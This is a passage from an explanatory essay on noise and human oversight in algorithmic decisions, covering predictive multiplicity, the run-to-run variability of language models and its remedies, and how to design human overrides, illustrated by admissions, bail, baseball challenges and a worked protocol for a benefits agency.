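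### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose a college has two models that predict which applicants would graduate. Each is right about 850 of 1,000 applicants.

| | Model B is right | Model B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A is right** | 790 | 60 |
| **Model A is wrong** | 60 | 90 |

Two models can each be 85% accurate on the same 1,000 applicants and still disagree about 120 of them. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. The models could disagree about as few as 0 or as many as 300 applicants, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

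Each model would pass a noise audit on its own because it always gives the same answer for the same applicant. The two models differ in the way that two judges with settled views do. Whichever model the college chooses will judge 60 of the 120 disputed applicants correctly, which is no better than a coin toss, so a reviewer who could judge more than half of them correctly would improve on it.

If the college uses one model for everybody, it applies a single standard, but that standard changes when it retrains the model or buys another. Roy and colleagues asked each model for a score out of 100 and a yes-or-no recommendation. The score that best separated yes from no was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. An employer that keeps the same pass mark when it changes models may become stricter or more lenient without meaning to, as a court may when one judge replaces another.

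### An experiment in college admissions

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tests whether disagreements between models affect university applicants when people make the final decision. A highly selective American university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on the predicted chance of admission. The researchers trained two models of the same type, one on the previous year's applications and the other on those from the previous two years. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 admissions cycle.

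For each application, the team randomly chose which model's score to show the officers. The officers saw only that score and didn't know which model had produced it. The experiment therefore tested whether the uncertainty in the scores carried over into their decisions, not how they would respond to a warning about it.

Among applicants whose two scores differed, about 4.4% got in when the officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and it didn't grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened.

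The arbitrary choice of model made little difference to who got in, which is encouraging for supporters of a human final say. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the officers may have given the score little weight. Admission rates rose with the score, but that would have happened even if nobody had looked at it, because the team had trained the models to predict admission. Officers who ignore a score avoid its noise but also lose any useful information in it.

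The data are compatible with a modest increase of about one percentage point, which would raise a typical disputed applicant's chance of admission by roughly a quarter. The two models also learned from different years of data, so some of their disagreement may reflect changes in who applied. The university presented the score as a rough guide and never used it as a cut-off. In Kentucky, where a law turned risk scores into recommendations, Albright found that judges' decisions did change at the cut-off.

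The experiment also didn't test whether two officers would reach the same decision about the same applicant, so the officers may have filtered out the models' noise while adding a lot of their own.

### Facts that people enter

A formula gives consistent answers only if it gets consistent inputs, and people often supply those inputs. In Virginia, for example, pretrial officers decide whether untaxed work counts as a job. Suppose the employment question is worth two points, and two officers would answer it differently for 100 of 1,000 defendants. If 15 of those 100 are within two points of a cut-off, their treatment depends on which officer fills in the form.

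That is still noise, but the formula limits it. An officer's opinion of a defendant's job can't count for more than two points, whereas a judge working without a formula can give the job any weight she likes. A court can also measure this noise by having two officers fill in the form for the same defendants.

Language models can accept a caseworker's notes instead of a form, so the writer's style becomes part of the input. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), adding informal filler words to the texts being judged changed about 12% of a Llama model's verdicts but only about 2% of a GPT model's. Software that reads paper records can also introduce differences. When Suzuki processed 16 documents at a time without special precautions, the extracted text changed in 13 of 42 documents with scanned pages.

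### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to reduce this noise is to use one fixed version of a model and set its temperature to zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that fixed versions at temperature zero still varied on 0.13% to about 10% of items, depending on the model. Many newer services don't offer the setting. Of the 14 that Suzuki tested, eight rejected a temperature of zero and four ignored it.

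Suzuki removed the variation by running a freely available model, Gemma 4 31B, on dedicated hardware, with software that stops other requests from affecting an answer. Each of the 70 requests then got exactly the same text all ten times. In a test with several requests at once, the precaution made the work take 18% longer. But moving the system to a different type of graphics chip altered the text of 659 of 776 assessments and changed the verdict in 34. Suzuki's company built the system, and nobody outside it has yet reproduced the results.

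A model that always gives the same answer to the same file can still treat equally strong claims differently, because the claimants' files won't be identical. If a filler word or a surname can change the answer, one claimant may win and the other lose, and rerunning the model will give the same unfair result.

Another remedy is to run the model several times and take the majority answer. Suppose a model would grant a claim in 90% of runs. Two people with the same file would get different answers 18% of the time from single runs, but less than 2% of the time if each got the majority answer from five runs. If the model would grant the claim in only 70% of runs, voting would reduce the rate of different answers from 42% to 27%. Voting therefore helps least in close cases, where most of the noise is.

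Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 22 OpenAI models 45 cases, ten times each, and asked how urgently the person needed care. Taking the majority answer lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points. It helps when a model is usually right about a case and hurts when the model is usually wrong, and in this study the two effects roughly cancelled out.

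Choosing the least urgent of the ten answers raised accuracy by four points, because it corrected the models' bias towards exaggerating how urgent cases were. But the rule could be dangerous. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so the study provides little evidence of how often the rule would send a seriously ill person home.

Repeated runs are at least cheap. Suzuki estimates that the commercial tests cost $1,291 for at least 9,800 requests, or no more than about 13 cents each, even though many included long documents. Five runs would cost well under a dollar, whereas averaging the judgements of 12 underwriters requires paying all 12. But extra computation doesn't always make decisions more consistent. Gao and Jiang also tried a procedure in which one model represents the applicant and another the employer. It used about nine calls per decision, and the result still changed for 28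 of the 191 applicants with GPT-5.5 and 21 with Claude Opus 4.7.

Combining several models makes the result depend less on which one is chosen. The college could train many models on slightly different data and average their predictions. Averaging can't correct mistakes the models share. The three models in the legal study tended to waver on different questions, but they agreed with one another 70–79% of the time and with the courts only about half the time. A panel of them might be more consistent without being much more accurate. Landon and colleagues' six models split three to three on two of the four hospital cases, so a hospital that combined models would need a way to break ties. It would also have to pay several suppliers and repeat its tests whenever one of them changed its model.

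Written rules can also make a language model more consistent. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a medical triage system in which a language model follows clinical guidelines. In 47 of 50 test cases, the system gave the right level of urgency on all ten runs. A language model that searched the web instead of using the guidelines changed its answer between runs in 13 of the 50 cases.

### How much of the argument survives

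The argument from noise mostly holds for a fixed formula, because the formula adds no noise of its own and inconsistent data entry can change its result only as far as its weights allow. A machine-learning model that nobody retrains is just as repeatable. But when an equally accurate model would have given an applicant the opposite answer, getting the same answer from the first model every time doesn't make that answer any better justified.

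The argument that algorithms are free of noise is much weaker for language models. Kahneman and his co-authors defined an algorithm as a fixed procedure, but a commercial language model may answer the same request differently an hour later. The studies in which formulas beat clinicians do not show that language models would too, because the formulas did better partly by always giving the same answer to the same case. An organisation that wants to replace people with a language model to reduce noise therefore has to measure the noise of both.

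A noise audit is easier to run on a model than on an underwriter. An underwriter who sees the same file twice may remember it, but an insurer can send a model the same file a hundred times, with the facts reordered and the names changed, before the model prices any real policies.

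## How to design a human override

An agency that keeps human overrides has to decide who may make them, which reasons justify them, what they can change, whether the reviewer sees the algorithm's answer before forming her own, and how many she may make. Researchers have tested some of these choices directly, mostly on volunteers who had no information about a case beyond the algorithm's inputs. The evidence on the other choices is indirect.

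### Who may override

The simplest policy lets everyone who reviews cases override the algorithm. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, that would have been a mistake for about 90% of judges, but letting no one override it would have wasted the skill of the other 10%. Angelova and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct policy on human oversight, because its effect depends on how well the people involved can predict.

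A court could instead reserve overrides for judges with a good record, but a record takes a long time to establish. Suppose a judge's overrides are right 60% of the time, which is enough to improve decisions if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. After 20 overrides, she will typically have got 12 right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well a quarter of the time. After 100, she will typically have got about 60 right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well only about 3% of the time. A judge who overrides the algorithm once a fortnight needs almost four years to reach 100.

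Restricting the power to override also means that a claimant's result could depend on whether her file happens to go to an official who has it. An agency can reduce this problem by letting any official flag a case and sending the flagged cases to those with good records. Training is another option. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider defendants' finances when setting money bail, as the better judges did, but they haven't tested whether this works.

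Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. Even a skilled referee lacks the time if she has only five minutes per ruling.

### Which reasons count

An agency can limit overrides to cases where an official knows a fact missing from the algorithm's data. An official could then override a refusal because the claimant was in hospital, but not because she sounded honest or because the official thinks the rules are too strict. This should prevent the most harmful overrides, in which people reweigh facts the algorithm has already counted. The best evidence for this rule comes from Allegheny County, where call screeners corrected faulty scores by looking up families' records.

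Some facts missing from the data are useless, like the out-of-state addresses that misled the less accurate bail judges. The rule therefore has to specify which missing facts can justify an override.

Written reasons let somebody check whether an official followed the rule. But they take time to write and can turn into stock phrases, such as "flight risk", which Kentucky judges could use to reject a recommendation. Stock phrases are harder to use on a form that requires the fact, the document that proves it and the part of the rule it affects. Any list of permitted reasons will leave somebody out, such as a claimant who missed her deadline because she was sitting with a dying child. An agency therefore needs a way to handle unlisted reasons, perhaps by requiring a second official to agree.

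### Adjusting the answer or correcting the facts

An override usually replaces the algorithm's answer with the reviewer's. A more limited version lets the reviewer adjust the algorithm's answer slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether this makes people more willing to use an algorithm they know to be imperfect. Participants predicted American high school students' national percentiles on a maths test. They had nine facts about each student, and the researchers told them that a statistical model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, and most had to choose in advance between the model's forecasts and their own.

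| What people could do with the model's 20 forecasts | First experiment: share choosing the model | Second experiment: share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Replace any 10 of them | 73% | Not tested |
| Move each by up to 10 points | 76% | 71% |
| Move each by up to 5 points | Not tested | 71% |
| Move each by up to 2 points | Not tested | 68% |

People wanted some control but didn't much care how little they got. Those who could make changes also predicted more accurately, because fewer of them rejected the model.

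In a third experiment, people made ten forecasts, learned how far off they had been, and chose a method for ten more. The average error was 17.9 points for those who chose limited adjustment, 18.2 for those who left the model alone, 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own judgement. Some of the gap could be due to differences between the people who chose each method. But people randomly offered limited adjustment also did better than those offered free adjustment, and they were just as satisfied in the first round.

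*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same task but found a less encouraging result. Its 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, knowing that the two were equally accurate. Those who had to submit the forecast unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. When people could adjust the forecast freely, that share rose by seven percentage points, but the average error also rose, from 17.4 to 18.0.

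The participants were also poor at catching serious mistakes. They adjusted only 60% of the worst quarter of forecasts, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors, and they made smaller adjustments to the worst ones. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed as an "emergency brake". This is a little harsh, because the participants had only the facts that the model had used. A forecast is badly wrong when a student's recorded facts are misleading, and the participants could not have identified those students from the same facts.

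The two studies are consistent because people would have behaved differently without the option to adjust. In the first, many would have ignored the model and done much worse, so letting them adjust its forecasts did more good than harm. In the second, they would have submitted the forecast unchanged, so adjusting it only added errors. Limited adjustment is therefore a good way to win over staff who are free to ignore an algorithm, such as doctors with an optional tool. An agency that can require its staff to use an algorithm gains much less from letting them adjust it.

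Small adjustments also can't account for a decisive fact that the formula misses, such as a broken leg. If a formula gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema, a reviewer with a ten-point limit can lower it only to 80%, even if she can see that his leg is in a cast. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large changes may help when people have important information the algorithm lacks. Cut-offs make the problem worse. Suppose an agency pays anyone who scores at least 50 and lets officials move scores by up to five points. Officials can then change the result for people near the cut-off, even without a good reason, but they can't help someone who scored 12 because her hospital stay wasn't on file.

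For that claimant, it is better to let the official enter the hospital stay and recalculate. The rule then determines how much the stay counts, and every official who enters it gets the same result. The evidence for this design is indirect. Einhorn's biopsy study suggested that people tend to be better at finding relevant facts than at combining them.

The agency has to check the facts officials enter, because officials can slant them to get the answer they want, as pretrial officers in Virginia can. It still needs ordinary overrides for facts that don't fit the form and for mistakes in the code.

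### Whose answer comes first

Most decision tools show their recommendation at the start. Catalonia's RisCanvi system, for example, rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, and an official confirms or changes the rating. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal et al., 2024) reports that officials disagreed with the system only 3.2% of the time, although 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk reoffended. Some of those high-risk ratings may have been reasonable warnings, but officials can easily stop forming their own view if they never write it down.

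One remedy is to make the reviewer answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them. Some people saw these immediately, while others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. The researchers call these three obstacles "cognitive forcing" because they are meant to make people think.

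Together, the three obstacles significantly reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, but didn't eliminate the problem. People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy thinking hard. An agency could therefore expect complaints from staff, and perhaps little improvement among those who most need it. The reduction was measured for all three obstacles combined, so it doesn't establish how well answering first works by itself.

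Agudo and colleagues tested only the order. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements whether defendants in three cases were guilty. A fictitious AI agreed with the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third.

| | Judged before seeing the AI's answer | Judged after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Correct in both cases when the AI was right | 35% | 63% |

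The AI's answer swayed people towards it, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. The people who had judged first then saw the AI's answer and could confirm or change their own, and most of the advantage of thinking independently disappeared. In the case where the AI was wrong, only 43% of them ended up with the correct answer, compared with 34% of the others at the equivalent step, a difference that could be due to chance.

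The heart-sound experiment of November 2026 was even less favourable to asking for a first answer. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that when every recommendation was wrong, doctors who answered before seeing the recommendation were 52% accurate, while those who saw it first were 65% accurate. So an agency has little reason to expect that asking for a first answer will protect its claimants.

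Showing reviewers the algorithm's answer first can be an advantage if the algorithm is better than they are. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw the model's forecast before making their own stayed within about 8 points of it on average, and none of them had an average error above 28 points. People who didn't see the model's forecast made forecasts that were much further from it and sometimes far less accurate.

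A reviewer's first answer is still worth recording, because without it an agency can't tell whether a reviewer who agrees with the algorithm would have reached the same answer alone. Campagner and colleagues point out that organisations can record the human's first judgement, the algorithm's output, the final decision and, where possible, the truth. Answering twice takes longer, so it makes sense to ask for first answers only in a random sample of cases.

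### How many overrides to allow

In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players appeal a limited number of an umpire's calls to a camera system. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through an area in front of the batter, and a ball if it didn't. Cameras now track every pitch, but the umpire's call stands unless a player challenges it. The Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026) explains that only the batter, catcher or pitcher can do so, by immediately tapping his cap or helmet. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the cameras show that the player was wrong.

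This limits failed challenges rather than total challenges. A team that is right with probability *p* each time can make an average of 2/(1 − *p*) challenges before running out, if the game lasts long enough. That is ten for a team that is right 80% of the time and two and a half for one that is right 20% of the time.

Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season of the ABS challenge system, and 5,686 of them (54%) overturned the call, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Catchers, who see the pitch from directly behind the plate, succeeded 59% of the time, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. In the first three weeks, players challenged only about one in 39 ball-or-strike calls, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. Umpires still decided nearly every pitch, and the machine corrected a small number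 of calls that players had good reason to doubt.

Limiting challenges also affected when teams used them. Báo Quảng Ninh's *"Trọng tài robot" đảo ngược 54% quyết định bị khiếu nại*, a Vietnamese report on the season, gives a success rate of 61% in the first three innings, with an average of 1,005 challenges per inning over the season. In the ninth inning, usually the last, players made 1,366 challenges and won 40%. An unused challenge is worthless once the game ends, so teams had little reason not to challenge doubtful calls. If an agency gave officials ten overrides a month, they might likewise use them less carefully as the month ended, or the agency might refuse a good claim because the official had none left.

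Rationing challenges also leaves errors in place when nobody complains. Tampa Bay's Yandy Díaz batted 686 times without making a challenge. A few bad calls do him little harm, but a claimant who doesn't complain may lose her income. Baseball teams use up their challenges when they get them wrong, but it would be unfair to apply that rule to claimants. Most have only one case, so losing the right to appeal after a mistake would either have no effect or be cruel. A limit makes more sense for officials who repeatedly make discretionary overrides, and it should count their failed ones.

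Baseball also shows that judging people by their success rate can be misleading. Among catchers with at least 75 challenges, Francisco Alvarez, Freddy Fermin and Drew Romo had the lowest success rates, at 47% or 48%, but all three were among the leading catchers in estimated runs prevented by their challenges. A player who challenges often, or when a call matters most, can help his team even if he is usually wrong.

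Small samples can mislead too. The Dodgers' manager banned the outfielder Andy Pages from challenging after Pages lost a challenge in the play-offs. Pages had been right in only 11 of 25 challenges during the season, but a batter with the average success rate would get 11 or fewer right more than a third of the time. His manager may have had other reasons to distrust his judgement, but the record alone was weak evidence against it.

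Requiring a second official to approve an override avoids the problems of a quota, but it takes twice the staff and may discourage people from raising doubts. The requirement needn't apply to overrides in both directions. Campagner and colleagues describe two simple ways to combine yes-or-no decisions from a human and an algorithm. One requires a yes from both, and the other requires a yes from only one.

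Suppose 700 of 1,000 claims are valid, and an algorithm and an official each decide 90% of valid claims and 90% of invalid ones correctly. The algorithm alone would wrongly refuse 70 people and wrongly pay 30. If the official reviews the 340 claims the algorithm refuses and can grant any of them, wrongful refusals fall to seven and wrongful payments rise to 57. This is an improvement if refusing a valid claim is the worse mistake. But these results depend on the official and the algorithm making unrelated mistakes, and an official who knows the algorithm refused a claim may repeat its mistake.

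### A protocol for a benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a year, some of them from people who missed a deadline. Its algorithm would refuse 3,000 of the claims. The body that sets the agency's rules has decided that one wrongful refusal is as bad as five wrongful payments. The agency can build its override system in six steps.

**1. Measure the noise.** Before changing anything, the agency gives the same 60 old files to ten officials, who judge them separately without seeing the algorithm's answers. Each official records the relevant facts and then the decision. If they disagree about whether a claimant was in hospital, the agency needs better records. If they agree that she was too weak to fill in the form but disagree about whether that is a good excuse, the agency needs a clearer rule or a human judgement. The agency also runs the algorithm on each file several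 times, changing names and wording if it uses a language model. The officials' reviews take 200 hours in total, at 20 minutes a file.

**2. Write the override rule.** The algorithm may grant claims by itself, but an official contacts the claimant before any refusal. The official then has three options.

- If the claimant supplies a fact the system can use, the official enters it with the evidence and recalculates.
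- If the system can't use the fact, or the code misapplies the law, the official overrides the refusal and records the fact, the evidence and the rule it affects.
- If the law asks for a judgement, such as whether there was "good cause", the official makes it and gives reasons. The algorithm has no say.

An official needs a colleague's approval to grant a claim for a reason outside the rule, or to refuse a claim that the algorithm would grant, for example after discovering a forged document. Nobody may override a decision because the cut-off seems too strict or too generous. There is no monthly limit on overrides that rest on documented facts.

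**3. Review a random sample twice.** After the time limit for appeals has passed, a computer randomly picks 200 refusals that nobody challenged and 100 grants. The sample is random because appeals and overrides reveal only the errors that somebody noticed. Two officials decide each case without seeing the algorithm's answer, the original decision or each other's view, and a third settles any disagreement. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal for experts to audit random samples of a medical AI system's work.

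If eight of the 200 refusals prove wrong, the agency can estimate that about 4% of its unchallenged refusals are wrong, though the true figure could plausibly be between 2% and 8%. With 2,700 such refusals a year, that is roughly 55 to 210 people who lost money without complaining. At 40 minutes per judgement, the two reviews of each case take 400 hours, about a quarter of one official's working year. The agency corrects any mistakes it finds and pays what it owes.

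**4. Score the overrides.** Staff check each override against records that arrive later, such as hospital, payroll or tax data, without knowing which official made the decision. They count overrides in each direction separately, because wrongful refusals do five times as much harm as wrongful approvals. The results might look like this.

| Kind of override | Number | Right | Share right | Share needed to break even | Net benefit, in wrongful payments avoided |
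|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal changed to a grant because of a documented fact | 180 | 153 | 85% | 17% | 738 |
| Refusal changed to a grant for a reason outside the rule | 60 | 9 | 15% | 17% | −6 |
| Grant changed to a refusal | 60 | 42 | 70% | 83% | −48 |

The officials were right in 68% of all overrides and in 70% of those that changed a grant to a refusal. But these grant-to-refusal overrides did more harm than good, because the 18 wrongful refusals they caused outweighed the 42 wrongful payments they prevented. The agency should require a hearing before any such override. The second row is too close to break-even to justify a change, so the agency should collect more cases.

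If the agency scores only overrides, an official can protect her record by never making one, so the agency also has to test what officials accept. Neely suggests putting known errors into reviewers' work and measuring how often they catch them. The agency could add 40 invented files a year to each official's queue, each with a wrong recommendation and a document that exposes it. An official who accepts 30 of them isn't checking, even if all her overrides are correct. The invented files would take up officials' time, and officials may learn to recognise them.

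**5. Keep appeals separate.** A refused claimant can appeal to someone who had no part in the original decision and whose score doesn't depend on the result. That person hears the claimant, interprets the law without relying on the code, and can reverse both the algorithm and the official. Appeals are free, and losing one doesn't affect the right to bring another. When an appeal reveals a mistake in the data or the code, the agency looks for other claimants with the same problem. Comparing successful appeals with the random sample also shows whether some groups of claimants appeal less often than others with equally good cases.

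**6. A named person answers for the rule.** One senior official is responsible for the algorithm, the override rule and the results. She publishes the noise audit, the error rate in the random sample, the scores for each kind of override, the share of planted errors that officials caught, and the outcomes of appeals. She can suspend the algorithm, and must do so when it crosses limits published in advance. For example, automatic recommendations might stop if more than 5% of sampled refusals are wrong. If there is a mistake in the code, she takes the blame, not the officials who followed the rule and recorded the facts honestly.

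### Scoring decisions when nobody can see the outcome

The fourth step works when later records can show whether a claimant met the conditions. If the same agency makes emergency loans, it faces the same selection problem as bail courts, because it can't find out whether the people it turns away would have repaid.

If a rota gives each official a similar mix of applicants, the agency can use the method that Angelova and colleagues applied to bail judges. They think it would work in many settings, as long as the organisation can measure what it is trying to achieve. A small agency may have too few cases for this method, but it could lend to a random tenth of the applicants just below the cut-off and see how many repay. It would lose some money on those loans but learn whether its rule was too strict.

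No later event can show whether caring for a dying child is a good enough excuse for a late form. In such cases, the agency can ask three officials to judge a sample of cases independently, without seeing the original result. Like any noise audit, this measures consistency rather than accuracy. If panels repeatedly disagree about carers' cases, the disagreement is probably about what the law should allow. The senior official should then refer the question to the body that sets the rules, with the case files and the reasons given on each side, and let officials keep deciding carers' claims until that body answers.
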